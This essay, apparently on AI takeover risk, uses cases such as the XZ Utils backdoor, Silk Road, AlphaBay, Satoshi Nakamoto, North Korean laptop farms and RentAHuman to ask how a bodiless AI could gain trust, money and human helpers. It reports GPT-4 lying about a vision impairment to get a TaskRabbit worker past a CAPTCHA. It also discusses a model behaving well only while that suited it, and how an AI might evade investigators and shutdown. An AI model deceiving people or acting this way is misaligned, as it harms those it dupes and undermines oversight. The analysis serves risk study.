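On 29 October 2021 Tan sent a small, harmless patch to the project's mailing list. Tan then sent more patches, all apparently fine, and also helped Collin in private. In April 2022 an account called Jigar Kumar began complaining that Tan's work was waiting too long for approval, and in May one called Dennis Ens asked whether anyone still maintained another part of the project. Collin apologised, and in June he explained that he had long-term mental health problems and that the project was an unpaid hobby. Ens expressed sympathy and suggested that Collin hand over some of the work.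 The security journalist Brian Krebs later noted that many of the email addresses behind this pressure had never appeared elsewhere on the internet, so they were probably fakes.

By the end of June Collin was calling Tan "practically a co-maintainer already". Six months later, 14 months after the first patch, Tan was adding code to the project directly, which a co-maintainer could do without anyone's approval (The Intercept, 2024). Tan published a first official release in March 2023 and waited almost another year before hiding a backdoor in the software. The backdoor would have let the attacker run commands on affected machines without logging in. An engineer discovered it in March 2024.

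As far as anyone has reported, Tan and Collin communicated only in writing. Through months of good dealings, Tan gave Collin firsthand evidence, the kind Granovetter ranks highest, and the other accounts supplied what looked like the community's opinion. Tan's patches were good evidence of skill but not of loyalty, because a patient enemy would have sent the same ones.

This was a favourable setting for a stranger trying to gain trust. Free software developers are used to judging contributors by their code, and here a single tired volunteer made the decision, with nobody else obviously available to help him. A bank appointing a director would normally meet the candidate and check where they had worked. But the attack mainly required more than two years of patient, skilled work to gain one position, and AI agents could do that sort of work on hundreds of projects at once.

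### Persuading strangers

Recent experiments show that language models can change people's minds considerably in a single conversation. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, tested 19 models on 707 political issues with 76,977 adults in the UK. Conversations averaged about nine minutes and moved opinions by an average of 9.4 points on a 100-point scale, compared with people who had no conversation. A month later, between 36 and 42 per cent of the effect of talking to GPT-4o remained.

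The models did best when they included many facts, or claims that sounded factual. In this task, giving them personal information about the participant added only about 0.4 points, which counts against the idea that influence always requires situated knowledge.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments covering 18,978 conversations with 6,923 participants, who were not told whether they were talking to a human. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who chose the issues and spent about eight paid hours preparing. AI moved opinions 4.6 points further than they did. It won over 48 per cent of the people who began by opposing its position, while the groups of human persuaders won over 24 to 34 per cent.

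Speed seems to explain most of the advantage. The debaters took a minute and a half to write a reply of about 54 words, while the AI produced nearly 300 words almost instantly. When the researchers slowed the AI down and shortened its messages to match, it did no better than debaters with extra coaching. A human campaign could make up some of this difference by using more people or AI.

The effects mostly faded within months. Among participants the researchers contacted again after five to ten months, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero. In another experiment, participants could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Those who had talked to an AI gave about 15 pence more than those who had talked to a professional canvasser. When they got a new bonus four and a half months later, neither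 conversation had a detectable effect.

*Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) reports two studies in which 14,779 people talked to an AI and then had the chance to sign a real petition with their name and email address. Persuasive conversations raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in one study and 19.7 in the other. The versions of the AI that changed opinions most were not the ones that produced the most signatures. The effect on signing was concentrated among people who already agreed with the cause, which makes it more useful for organising supporters than for overcoming opponents.

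All these experiments paid participants for their attention, and no rival was there to answer the AI. The persuaders were also strangers, and Hackenburg and colleagues say that the AI's advantage over the experts may not extend to persuaders whom people already know and trust. An official considering bending a rule for an AI can ask a colleague first. The experiments are strong evidence that an AI can win an argument in writing, but they don't show that it can keep someone's support once that support requires sacrifices.

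### Advisers and companions

People also seem to trust AI advisers before seeing evidence that they are reliable. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026), participants answered reasoning questions and then discussed five of them with an adviser. Some advisers always argued for the right answer and others always for the wrong one. When participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, a consistently right language model persuaded them 67 per cent of the time and a consistently wrong one 21 per cent. When they didn't learn the answer, the consistently wrong model persuaded them 48 per cent of the time, and the consistently right one did no better.

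Trust in the models was high from the start and fell only when participants saw mistakes. In an experiment that compared advisers, a language model persuaded participants 83 per cent of the time, and another person did so 65 per cent of the time. A good record also helped the models more than it helped people. The questions had no serious consequences and the relationship lasted five short chats, so trusting an adviser carried little risk. But Tan needed more than a year to earn the trust that many people now give a chatbot at once, at least on small matters. Many real decisions also resemble the version of the experiment without feedback, because nobody finds out for years whether the advice was good.

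Companion chatbots, designed for friendship or romance, can inspire much stronger feelings. In February 2023 the company behind one of them, Replika, switched off erotic conversations. Many users said their partner's personality had changed, and described their reaction as grief. The company restored the feature for existing users the next month. OpenAI replaced GPT-4o in ChatGPT in August 2025, but brought it back for paying customers within days because so many people who had grown fond of it protested.

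These users put pressure on a company on behalf of software, apparently unprompted by it. But they were probably among the most attached users, and complaining online takes little effort. It is much less clear how many would lend a companion money or lie to their employer for it. An AI seeking committed helpers might not need many, since it could talk to millions of people and concentrate on the few willing to do such things.

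### When anyone can write a good letter

A signal of honesty is informative only if it is harder for a cheat to send than for an honest person. Suppose 100 people apply to rent a flat and 20 of them are cheats. Writing a thoughtful letter takes an evening, and 60 of the 80 honest applicants write one, but only two of the cheats do. A landlord who receives such a letter can be about 97 per cent sure (60 out of 62) that the writer is honest. Once a language model can write the letter in seconds, all 100 applicants send one. The chance that a given writer is honest then falls to 80 per cent, the same as the landlord would have estimated without the letter.

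The landlord will then want something that is still hard to fake. A meeting takes a cheat an hour for every victim and lets the victim describe him to the police. A former landlord's phone number is worth more if the new landlord knows the former one. Guarantors are better still, because they lose something if they are wrong. In Medici Florence, friends called *mallevadori* put up money to guarantee an exile's good behaviour, and Padgett and Ansell quote a historian's remark that they risked their reputations and status as well. An AI with funds could post its own bond, but to get a respected guarantor it would first have to convince someone with a reputation to lose.

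Shared history is hard to fake for a different reason. A model can write ten years of old emails in an afternoon, but the supposed recipients will have no record of them. The accounts that pressed Collin had no history, which might have made anyone who checked suspicious. An AI can get round this only by starting early, as Tan did. Useful work is also becoming weaker evidence of trustworthiness as it gets easier to produce, so a maintainer who gets 50 excellent patches from a stranger has learned less about that stranger than Collin could reasonably have thought he had learned about Tan.

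This reasoning assumes that people notice when a signal has lost its value, but the evidence for that is discouraging. Hackenburg and colleagues found almost no relation between how many of a persuader's claims were false and how strongly participants felt that their partner had lied or made things up. They also report that research has not found that labelling messages as AI-generated makes them less persuasive. Landlords and banks lose money when they trust the wrong person, so they will probably adapt faster than someone chatting about politics. In the meantime, an AI could find plenty of people who still judge a letter by how well it is written.

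### Borrowing a firm's reputation

An AI may not have to earn trust from nothing. A customer trusts a bank clerk she has never met because the bank chose him and will usually pay if he makes a mistake. Granovetter quotes the economist Oliver Williamson's remark that a firm's reputation for fairness is an asset that it won't want to waste. An AI agent working for the same bank benefits from that reputation from its first day. The bank is in effect its guarantor, which also solves most of the problem of the agent having no legal identity.

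A model's developer has even more at stake. Millions of people may use copies of the same model, and if one copy cheats a customer, other customers have reason to doubt theirs, so the developer has a strong motive to keep the model honest. Good behaviour in one place also earns trust in many others, which no human newcomer can manage. The weakness is the same as with Tan's patches, since a model that behaved well only while this suited it would build an equally good record, and more people would be relying on it when it stopped.

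But the owner of a borrowed reputation can normally take it back. As long as the agent does what the bank wants, the trust adds more to the bank's power than to the agent's. If the agent turned against the bank, it might manage one very large fraud before anyone noticed. After that, the bank could lock it out of the accounts and telephone the customers. Some of them might still believe the agent, particularly if they had talked to it every day for years and hardly ever to the bank.

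## How far have people who acted only online got, and what exposed them?

An AI that no company vouched for would be in much the same position as a person known only online. Such people have started a currency, run drug markets with hundreds of thousands of customers and drawn salaries from employers who never met them in person. They are the closest human comparison, but an imperfect one, because they also had bodies, homes and pasts.

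### Satoshi Nakamoto

In October 2008 somebody using the name Satoshi Nakamoto published the design of Bitcoin, a digital currency that no bank issues, and released the software the following January. Nakamoto worked on it with other programmers by email and on forums, then withdrew in the spring of 2011. Nobody has established whether the name belonged to one person or several.

Nakamoto may own about 1.1 million bitcoins, judging by Bitcoin's public record of transactions. The Chinese business site Huxiu calculated in December 2026 that these would have been worth about $139 billion at the currency's 2025 peak, enough for twelfth place on Forbes's list of the richest people. Investigators often find people by tracing money to a bank or an exchange that knows who its customers are, but almost none of these coins have ever moved, so investigators have had almost nothing to trace.

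Reporters have therefore studied Nakamoto's writing. Two earlier attempts to identify Nakamoto failed, a *Newsweek* cover story in 2014 and an HBO documentary in 2024 (Fortune, 2026). In April 2026 John Carreyrou of the *New York Times* named Adam Back as Nakamoto. Back is a British computer scientist who invented Hashcash, a forerunner of Bitcoin. Unchained reports that Carreyrou searched 134,308 posts from three mailing lists, and that Back was the closest match in three separate analyses of writing style. Back shared 67 of Nakamoto's 325 hyphenation errors, nearly twice as many as the next suspect. He denies being Nakamoto.

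The security expert Bruce Schneier (2026), in *Is “Satoshi Nakamoto” Really Adam Back?*, found the article convincing but noted that it was written to be, and took no view. Jeff John Roberts (2026), in *What the latest search for Satoshi means for the crypto industry*, suspects confirmation bias. The method also has a more basic weakness, because some suspect always comes closest, even if the real author isn't on the list. In November 2026 a user of the social network X, with help from the AI model Grok, compared Nakamoto's style with that of 65 well-known Bitcoin figures and found that Elon Musk was the closest match. According to the Ukrainian site InternetUA, the user called this a hypothesis, not proof. Other studies have ranked Craig Wright highly, although the High Court in London ruled in 2024 that he was not Nakamoto and had forged documents on a large scale.

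The best proof of being Nakamoto would be a message signed with one of Nakamoto's early private keys, the secret numbers that control the coins. That proof may not stay reliable for much longer, because anyone with a large enough quantum computer could work out many of the early keys and sign as Nakamoto. In March 2026 Google researchers cut their estimate of the size needed to break Bitcoin's cryptography to fewer than 500,000 physical qubits, about a twentieth of earlier estimates.

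Bitcoin is the best evidence that somebody known only through text can start something that governments struggle to stop. It survived the departure of its founder, Satoshi Nakamoto, and China's 2021 ban on trading and mining it. But it survived because many people wanted to run the software. Nakamoto stopped directing them after little more than two years, and has gained no visible influence from the fortune in bitcoin.

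### Silk Road and AlphaBay

Ross Ulbricht opened Silk Road, a website for illegal drugs, in early 2011 and ran it under the name Dread Pirate Roberts. Users reached it through Tor, a network that hides where computers are, and paid in bitcoin. By October 2013 its sellers had sold about $183 million worth of drugs, as the appeal judge Gerard Lynch recounts in *United States of America v. Ulbricht* (2017), and Ulbricht had earned millions of dollars in commission.

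Investigators suspected at least two other men before they identified Ulbricht. Techdirt's *FBI's Case Against Silk Road Boss Is A Fascinating Read* describes one of the clues that led to him. A user called "altoid" promoted Silk Road on forums when it was new. Months later, altoid was looking for a programmer for a Bitcoin start-up and asked applicants to write to an email address that contained Ulbricht's full name. Ulbricht had also asked a technical question about Tor on a programmers' website under his own name, according to The Register (2013). He soon changed the account name, but the website still had the original.

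Agents then compared when Ulbricht used the internet at home with when Roberts was active on the site. They also took over a Silk Road staff member's account. On 1 October 2013 they watched Ulbricht enter a public library in San Francisco, and an agent using the staff account asked Roberts to look at a page that required him to log in. When he logged in, they arrested him with his laptop open. It held a journal, thousands of pages of chats with employees, the private key Roberts used to sign his posts, and about $18 million in bitcoin. The chats mentioned a trip to Thailand that matched an album on Ulbricht's Facebook page.

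Ulbricht had little idea what his money was buying offline. In the spring of 2013 he paid $650,000 in bitcoin to have five people murdered because he thought they threatened the site. He received what looked like a photograph of one body, but there is no evidence that anybody died, and prosecutors thought the supposed killer had tricked him. He also paid about $150,000 for inside information about the investigation to two online contacts, who were both the same corrupt federal agent. A judge sentenced Ulbricht to life in prison in 2015, and Donald Trump pardoned him in January 2025.

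AlphaBay, which a Canadian called Alexandre Cazes launched from Bangkok in 2014, grew much larger. It had only eight to ten staff, according to Lawfare's *Cybercrime Roundup*, but 40,000 sellers and more than 350,000 listings when it closed in July 2017. Silk Road had about 14,000 listings when it closed, according to the DEA's *AlphaBay, The Largest Online ‘dark Market,’ Shut Down* (2017). AlphaBay's users deposited about $450 million in bitcoin between May 2015 and February 2017. American prosecutors estimated in one document that Cazes's commission on these deposits was between $9 million and $18 million. In another, the Justice Department's *United States of America v. Alexandre Cazes* (2017), they put the site's total commissions at tens of millions or more. CoinDesk's *US Government Seizes Lambo and Crypto Millions from Dead Dark Web Kingpin* values his assets at $23 million.

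Here too an old message identified the owner. In December 2014, AlphaBay sent new users a welcome email with Cazes's personal email address in its header. Investigators learned of this in December 2016, according to prosecutors quoted by the Daily Beast. Cazes had used the same address and nicknames elsewhere on the web, and these led to his real name. As far as the published documents show, his Lamborghini and his houses in three countries didn't help identify him, though they were valuable assets for prosecutors to seize.

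On 5 July 2017 the authorities took AlphaBay offline, and Thai police arrested Cazes in Bangkok. They found his laptop open in his bedroom, still logged in as the administrator, because he had been trying to restart the site. He died in custody a week later, apparently by suicide, before he could be tried. Many of his customers moved to a rival market, Hansa, where new memberships rose eightfold. The Dutch police had secretly been running Hansa since 20 June, and users who knew its managers only as names on a screen couldn't tell that the police had replaced them.

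### Adding up clues

Investigators identify a person by ruling out everyone else. A clue that fits half of all people gives one bit of information, one that fits a quarter gives two, and one that fits a fraction *p* gives log<sub>2</sub>(1/*p*) bits. Since 2<sup>33</sup> is about 8.6 billion, 33 bits are enough to single out one of the eight billion people alive.

Suppose an anonymous writer posts at hours that suggest Central European Time, writes like a native speaker of Polish, and evidently maintains harbour cranes for a living. With invented but plausible figures, the sum looks like this:

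| Clue | Share of people who fit | Bits | People left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time zone | 1 in 16 | 4.0 | 500 million |
| Language | 1 in 200 | 7.6 | 2.5 million |
| Occupation | 1 in 10,000 | 13.3 | 250 |

The three clues supply less information than the table's total of almost 25 bits, because bits add up only if the clues are independent, and most Polish speakers live in that time zone. If nine in ten do, the time zone cuts 40 million Polish speakers to 36 million, so it supplies about 0.15 bits rather than four. The third clue fits one person in 10,000, which leaves 3,600 people, about fourteen times the 250 that the table suggests. Mentioning a birthday would reduce the 3,600 to about ten, so the writer is still not safe from discovery.

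An email address that contains a rare full name supplies nearly all 33 bits, which is why a single post did so much to expose Ulbricht. The case against Back consists of many smaller clues, some of which overlap. Two cryptographers who read the same mailing lists in the 1990s would probably share technical phrases, so each further shared phrase adds less evidence than it seems to.

Language models have made it much cheaper to identify the people behind online accounts. Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, took 338 users of the forum Hacker News who had linked their accounts to their LinkedIn profiles, and removed the links and other direct identifiers. An AI agent with web search then named 226 of them correctly and 25 wrongly, and made no guess for most of the rest, at a cost of $1 to $4 per person. In a larger test, a system of language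 models had to match 987 LinkedIn profiles to the right accounts among about 89,000. When set so that 99 per cent of its matches were correct, it found 45 per cent of the right accounts. An older method without language models found 0.1 per cent.

Lermen and colleagues acknowledge that these people were easier to find than most, because anyone who links to a LinkedIn profile isn't trying to hide. Identifying people who are trying to hide is harder to test, since there is usually no confirmed identity to check the result against. The agent found nothing that a skilled investigator would have missed, but an investigator might have needed hours for each person. People who rely on nobody bothering to look have therefore lost much of their protection. An AI could also use this ability to find out who it is dealing with, a kind of local knowledge that newcomers usually lack.

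### North Korean remote workers

The closest parallel to an AI agent with a job may be the North Koreans who work remotely for American companies under stolen names. They do ordinary programming and technical work, and the North Korean state takes much of their pay. One scheme placed workers at more than 100 companies under at least 80 stolen identities and brought in over $5 million, according to the Justice Department's *Two U.S. Nationals Sentenced for Facilitating Fraudulent Remote Information Technology Worker Scheme*.

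Everything in these jobs happened online except the delivery of the laptop. The company mailed it to its new employee, so someone had to receive it at an American address. Helpers kept the machines in "laptop farms" and let the workers operate them from abroad (Data Privacy and Security Insider, 2026). Christina Chapman ran one from her home in Arizona, where each laptop had a note naming the company and the stolen identity it was linked to. Investigators seized more than 90 of the laptops in October 2023.

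Prosecutors said Chapman's scheme brought in about $17 million from more than 300 companies over three years. According to Fortune (2025), she charged $176,850 for her help, about 1 per cent of the total. Finding people to supply a physical presence was evidently neither hard nor expensive.

The helpers were also the people the courts could reach. Chapman was sentenced to eight and a half years in prison in 2025. In April 2026, two men who had run another scheme were sentenced to nine years and nearly eight years. Two more sentences were the seventh and eighth given to American laptop hosts in five months, according to the Justice Department's *Two U.S. Nationals Sentenced for Facilitating Fraudulent Remote Information Technology Worker Schemes*. Oleksandr Didenko, a Ukrainian who sold stolen identities that workers used at 40 companies, got five years, according to the department's *Ukrainian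 National Sentenced in ‘Laptop Farm’ Scheme That Generated Income*. Most of the workers remain in countries that won't extradite them, and they can look for new jobs through new helpers.

### The Internet Research Agency

From about 2013 the Internet Research Agency, a company in St Petersburg, paid hundreds of people to post on social media under false names, many of them posing as Americans. Facebook estimated that up to 126 million people may have seen the company's posts on its site between 2015 and 2017. In 2018 American prosecutors charged the company and 13 Russians with interfering in the 2016 election. The prosecutors said the company's staff had got real Americans to hold political rallies, and had paid one American to build a cage on a lorry and another to dress as Hillary Clinton in prison uniform.

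The staff filled gaps in their local knowledge by asking people. One of them, posing as an American, learned from a Texan activist that the campaign should concentrate on "purple states", where either party might win. This was common knowledge, but the exchange shows how readily a stranger will explain things to someone who seems to be on the same side. The agency didn't work entirely online, since two of its employees had toured the United States in 2014 to gather information.

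The reach of Russia's Internet Research Agency was much greater than its measurable effect. The political scientist Gregory Eady and colleagues reported in *Nature Communications* in 2023 that 1 per cent of the Twitter users in their sample accounted for 70 per cent of exposure to the agency's posts. Most of these users were already strongly Republican. The researchers found no meaningful relationship between exposure and changes in attitudes or voting. An earlier study by the sociologist Christopher Bail and colleagues followed 1,239 Twitter users in late 2017 and also found no significant effect on their political views. Neither study covered Facebook or Instagram, and neither could rule out a small effect, which might matter in a close election.

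By 2015 journalists had described the agency's office with help from former employees. In 2017 Facebook traced about $100,000 of advertising to its accounts, and some of the buyers had paid in roubles. The agency nevertheless lasted until 2023, and none of the 13 Russians has stood trial. Its founder, Yevgeny Prigozhin, was a wealthy ally of the Russian government, and his position protected the staff better than their false names did.

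### Truth Terminal

One widely reported case involved an AI. In 2024 Andy Ayrey, a developer in New Zealand, set up an account on X for a language model called Truth Terminal, which posted obscene jokes and talked about a religion based on an old internet meme. The investor Marc Andreessen sent it $50,000 in bitcoin as a grant. In October somebody unconnected with Ayrey created a cryptocurrency named after the meme, and Truth Terminal promoted it. By November the coins in circulation were worth more than $1 billion at the market price. Admirers had sent some of the coins to Truth Terminal's wallet, and newspapers called the model the first AI millionaire.

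But Ayrey vetted the posts and controlled the wallet, so Truth Terminal couldn't have spent the money without his consent. Nobody could have collected the $1 billion either, because a large sale would have driven the price down. Within months, the coin had lost more than 90 per cent of its value. The episode is good evidence that a language model can attract attention and gifts from people who know it is a machine, but very weak evidence that a model can hold on to wealth, since the model never controlled the money and nobody tried to take it away.

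### The cases nobody hears about

Most of what is known about people who acted only online comes from trials, so the record overrepresents those who were careless or unlucky. It also overrepresents those who did well, because prosecutors and reporters take little interest in small failures. Suppose 1,000 people start secret online businesses. Nine hundred give up within weeks, 90 make a modest living and retire unnoticed, and ten grow large, of whom the police catch eight. A reader of the court records would see only eight people who made a fortune and went to prison, even though 99 per cent of those who tried made no fortune and more than 99 per cent were never caught.

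Nakamoto and whoever played Jia Tan in the attack on XZ Utils are rare examples of people who became famous without being identified. There may be many more whose aliases never attracted attention, and nobody can estimate how many from the cases that ended in court.

### Arresting a person and stopping a program

Investigators identified Ulbricht and Cazes mostly from text, in old posts and an email header. Their bodies mattered at the next stage, when the police arrested each man while his laptop was open and unlocked. An AI has no body to arrest, and it doesn't take foreign holidays or buy expensive cars. It might also be less vain than Ulbricht, who wrote in his journal that somebody would one day tell him about Silk Road without knowing that he had created it.

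In other ways an AI agent is more exposed than a person like Ulbricht. It can act only while running on somebody's computer, and the computer's owner normally knows who is paying for it and can log what the agent does. A hosting company can stop the agent in minutes by closing the account, without an arrest or a trial. The agent's bank and email provider can close its accounts just as quickly. If copies are running elsewhere, someone has to find and stop those too, and a state that sheltered them could make this as difficult as arresting the staff of the Internet Research Agency.

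Records also help only when somebody reads them. Cazes's address was in old emails for two years before investigators learned of it, and the Philadelphia police didn't hear about Claude's false tip for almost twelve weeks. Silk Road and AlphaBay each ran for roughly two and a half years before the police closed them. An AI that worked much faster than Ulbricht could do more in that time, though it would also produce more transactions and messages for investigators to connect.

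Leaving $139 billion untouched has probably helped to keep Nakamoto's identity secret, but a hidden AI that wanted strategic leverage would have to spend its money on computing, staff and favours. Each payment would give somebody a reason to ask where the money came from.

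## Can physical work be directed from a distance?

The photograph that Ross Ulbricht received as proof of a murder was apparently fake. An employer who can't watch the work depends on evidence from the worker, who may find it easier to fake the evidence than to do the work. This is the principal-agent problem, and an AI without a body would face it whenever it wanted someone to move, repair or look at something.

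### Paying someone you can't watch

Suppose an AI wants to know whether the roof of an empty warehouse in Gdańsk leaks. It offers a local man $60 to look inside after a wet night. Going there costs him $30 in time and bus fares, but he could stay at home and report that the roof is dry. If the AI finds out, it won't pay him the $60, and a bad rating will cost him another $40 in future work. A man who cares only about money will go if

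chance of being caught × what he would lose ≥ cost of doing the job

He would lose $100, so the chance of being caught has to be at least 30 per cent. The terms of the job can change that figure a lot.

| Terms | He would lose | Chance of being caught must be at least |
|---|---|---|
| Payment in advance, no ratings | $0 | No chance is high enough |
| Payment in advance, ratings | $40 | 75% |
| Payment after a check, no ratings | $60 | 50% |
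| Payment after a check, ratings | $100 | 30% |
| The same, with ten more jobs if this one goes well | $400 | 7.5% |

Payment after a check usually involves escrow, where a third party holds the money until the employer approves the work. In the last row, each further job would leave the man $30 better off, which adds $300 to what he has to lose. Repeat work therefore gives him more to lose than any of the other terms, but an AI that needs only one job done in an unfamiliar town can't credibly offer it.

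Photographs make the man more likely to be caught if he lies, but they help less if he can send an old picture or generate a new one. The AI may also reject honest reports. If it rejects one in ten, the man runs a 10 per cent risk even when he does the job, so a liar's chance of being caught has to rise to 40 per cent. Escrow also requires the man to trust the AI to release the money.

### What an absent manager can check

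Photographs can be a very effective way to supervise from a distance when the job is to be present. In *Incentives Work*, Esther Duflo, Rema Hanna and Stephen Ryan (2012) studied one-teacher village schools in Rajasthan. In some of them, a pupil photographed the teacher and the class at the start and end of each day, using a camera with tamper-proof date and time stamps. The teachers' pay depended on how many days of attendance the photographs showed. Teachers in these schools were absent 21 per cent of the time, compared with 42 per cent in the others, and their pupils' test scores improved.

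Quality is harder to check from a distance. In *Monitoring Corruption* (2007), Benjamin Olken studied more than 600 Indonesian villages that were building roads with public money. He sent engineers to dig samples from the finished roads and estimate what the materials had cost. Telling villages that a government audit was certain, when the usual chance was 4 per cent, cut the share of spending that was missing by about eight percentage points, but roughly a fifth was still missing. A photograph would not have shown that gravel was missing under the road's surface.

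Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom showed in 1991 that rewarding what an employer can measure may draw effort away from what the employer can't. The man in Gdańsk might photograph the roof carefully and ignore the drains. He might also notice that a neighbour's lorries block the entrance every morning, but not mention it because nobody asked. A distant manager can check an answer more easily than it can notice a question it failed to ask.

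Ride-hailing companies already direct millions of drivers through an app. Their main advantage is that the customer is in the car and can complain. The drivers still have knowledge that the software lacks. In 2019 the television station WJLA filmed drivers at Reagan National Airport, near Washington, switching off their apps together just before flights landed. The software registered a shortage of cars and raised fares, and the drivers then switched the apps back on.

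### GPT-4 and the TaskRabbit worker

The best-known case of an AI getting a person to do something is from 2023. Before OpenAI released GPT-4, the Alignment Research Center, whose evaluation team later became METR, tested whether the model could acquire resources and avoid being shut down. During the test, the model had to get past a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep programs out. It messaged a worker on TaskRabbit, a site for hiring people for odd jobs. The worker asked, half joking, whether it was a robot. GPT-4 replied that it had a vision impairment, and the worker solved the puzzle.

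GPT-4 is often said to have hired a human by itself. A few months later, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell pointed out how much the researchers had helped. A researcher suggested using TaskRabbit, supplied the account and operated the website, because the model couldn't browse. The researcher also prompted the model to reason aloud, and its reasoning included a plan to hide what it was. GPT-4 came up with the lie itself, and the lie worked. But the job needed no local knowledge, and the result was easy to check because the website either accepted the solution or didn't. The testers concluded that the model was ineffective at surviving and spreading on its own. Current agents can do the browsing and writing that the researcher did for GPT-4.

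### RentAHuman

In February 2026 the programmers Alexander Liteplo and Patricia Tani opened RentAHuman, a website where AI agents can hire people for jobs that need a body. According to *At RentAHuman, AI Is the Boss and Humans Are ‘Meatworkers’* (Becher, 2026), an agent can search profiles by place and hourly rate, or post a task for people to apply to. The worker sends proof, typically a photograph with a time or location attached, and the agent then releases the money from escrow. These terms are nearly the same as those in the fourth row of the table.

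The site has attracted far more workers than jobs. In March, when over 590,000 people had signed up, Tani told Becher that they had completed more than 5,500 jobs. That is about one job for every 107 workers. Registrations have since almost stopped growing. JURIST's *A Website Puts Human Labor Up for Rent* (2026), published in July, reported 776,000, and the site's home page, RentAHuman's *Hire humans for any task*, showed a little over 787,000 in early December. The home page doesn't show how many tasks have been completed.

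Even a listing marked "completed" may not mean that anyone did the work. In *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans*, Mehta and Deshkumar (2026) examined 303 listings on 20 February. Thirty-seven were marked "completed", and 35 of these showed no worker in any of the available places. Requesters can evidently close a task without hiring anyone through the site, so Tani's figure is hard to assess without knowing what it counts.

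Most of the employers also seem to be people. For *Measuring Proof Burden in Public Bounty Listings* (YeckehZaare, 2026), two coders independently read the listings that the site's search returned on 31 May, and a third settled their disagreements. Of the 779 that advertised a real task, 676 were labelled "human", 72 were labelled as an agent or bot, and 31 were labelled "other". Nobody can verify the labels, and the 72 came from only 20 displayed names. Requesters had already cancelled 404 of the 779. Liteplo also told El País that most listings come from humans who run or use agents. The newspaper's report, *Hire a human* (Pérez Colomé, 2026), described the site's success as symbolic for now.

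The jobs are mostly small. An artist in Budapest paid someone $70 to stand in a square for two hours with a sign about being hired by an AI. Someone else earned €9 for walking in circles in front of Porto's city hall for ten minutes and filming it, without learning why. Just under half of the listings YeckehZaare studied required physical action. Requesters asked for a photograph in 37.1 per cent of listings, proof of identity in 30.9 per cent, video in 26.6 per cent and proof of location in only 10.7 per cent. A photograph without a location is weak evidence that a worker visited a particular building.

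Workers have trouble checking their employers too. In *La inteligencia artificial llevaba años amenazando con quitarnos el trabajo*, Parolari (2026) reports that some told El País they had received few offers or had difficulty getting paid, and adds that the site's documentation allows for a person to approve payments. The Decoder's *Journalist rents out his body to AI agents and earns nothing* recounts how the *Wired* reporter Reece Rogers offered to work for $5 an hour and earned nothing in two days. One agent offered him $110 to deliver flowers to Anthropic on behalf of an AI start-up, then sent ten messages in 24 hours when he hesitated. On another job, the meeting point changed while he was on his way.

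RentAHuman shows that software can order physical work and pay for it. It provides little evidence yet about how well an AI manages workers, because so few AIs appear to have tried. Demand may be low partly because agents rarely have their own money and their owners can usually hire someone directly. The café and shop that Andon Labs' agents ran are better tests of management, though Andon Labs itself employed the staff.

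### Paul Le Roux's crews

Criminals and spies have directed much more ambitious work from a distance, often while others were trying to stop them. Most of what we know about these operations again comes from trials, which record in unusual detail how the managers kept control.

The programmer Paul Le Roux made hundreds of millions of dollars from an online pharmacy that sold painkillers to Americans. He lived mostly in Manila and ran much of the business by email, as the journalist Evan Ratliff describes in *The Mastermind* (2019). Licensed American doctors approved the orders and licensed American pharmacists filled them, so the business got its local knowledge and professional standing from them. Le Roux could easily check that orders were being delivered, because customers complained when their pills didn't arrive.

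Le Roux then moved into weapons, drugs and gold, where no customer could check the work for him. He relied on managers who hired former soldiers and supervised them on the spot. One manager, Dave Smith, stole from him, and Le Roux had him killed. In 2012 Le Roux ordered the murder of Catherine Lee, an estate agent in the Philippines who he thought had cheated him. According to the Supreme Court's opinion in *Samia v. United States* (2023), police later found photographs of her body on the phone of one of the killers. The photographs were real, unlike the one that had fooled Ulbricht, and they became evidence against the men who took part.

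The business failed because an employee who had begun working with American drug agents lured Le Roux to Liberia in September 2012, where police arrested him. Le Roux agreed to cooperate and went on writing to his subordinates as if he were free. They were used to getting their orders on a screen and couldn't tell that the government was now reading the messages, much as Hansa's customers didn't notice that the Dutch police had taken over. A year later, police in Thailand arrested Joseph Hunter, the manager who had organised Lee's murder, after he agreed to kill for men he believed were Colombian traffickers.

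### Jan Marsalek's spies in Britain

Jan Marsalek, an Austrian, was chief operating officer of the payments company Wirecard until it collapsed in 2020, when he fled to Russia. From there he directed a group of Bulgarians living in Britain who spied for Russia between 2020 and 2023. His contact was Orlin Roussev, who worked in Great Yarmouth from a former guesthouse full of surveillance equipment. The two men exchanged nearly 80,000 messages on Telegram.

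Marsalek chose the targets, who included the investigative journalists Christo Grozev and Roman Dobrokhotov, and could pass on details of their flights. The group's members followed the journalists across Europe, flew on the same planes, and sent back photographs and reports of what he couldn't see from Moscow. Roussev managed them through Biser Dzhambazov, so Marsalek directed the work through two intermediaries.

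He could check that a photograph showed the right man, but he knew much less about the group. Dzhambazov was hiding an affair with another of the spies, Vanya Gaberova, from his partner, Katrin Ivanova, and had told Ivanova that he had brain cancer. Gaberova told the court that he had also claimed to work for Interpol. The more ambitious plans, such as kidnapping a journalist, never went beyond talk. British police arrested the group in February 2023 and found the messages on Roussev's devices. In May 2025 a judge sentenced six people to between five and almost eleven years in prison, but Marsalek is still at large.

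The group was slow and expensive, but it operated for more than two years in a country with a capable security service. An AI could have written Marsalek's half of the 80,000 messages. It would have had more trouble recruiting Roussev, who had known Marsalek for years, and offering the backing of a state that could provide money, flight records and a refuge.

### Saboteurs hired over Telegram

Since 2022, people working for Russia have also recruited strangers for single acts of sabotage. In *Russia's Shadow War Against the West*, Seth Jones (2025) counted 34 Russian attacks in Europe in 2024, up from 12 the year before. Many of the recruits are young, short of money and known to their employer only as an account on Telegram. A Lithuanian court convicted a Ukrainian who, at 17, helped set fire to an IKEA store in Vilnius for an old BMW and a promise of €10,000.

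On 20 March 2024, men set fire to a warehouse in Leyton, east London, that held aid and satellite equipment for Ukraine. Dylan Earl, a 20-year-old drug dealer in Leicestershire, had arranged the attack for a contact in the Wagner Group, a Russian mercenary organisation. Earl recruited a man in Croydon, who recruited others to carry it out. The recruits knew London, so the contact didn't need to. The fire caused about £1 million of damage.

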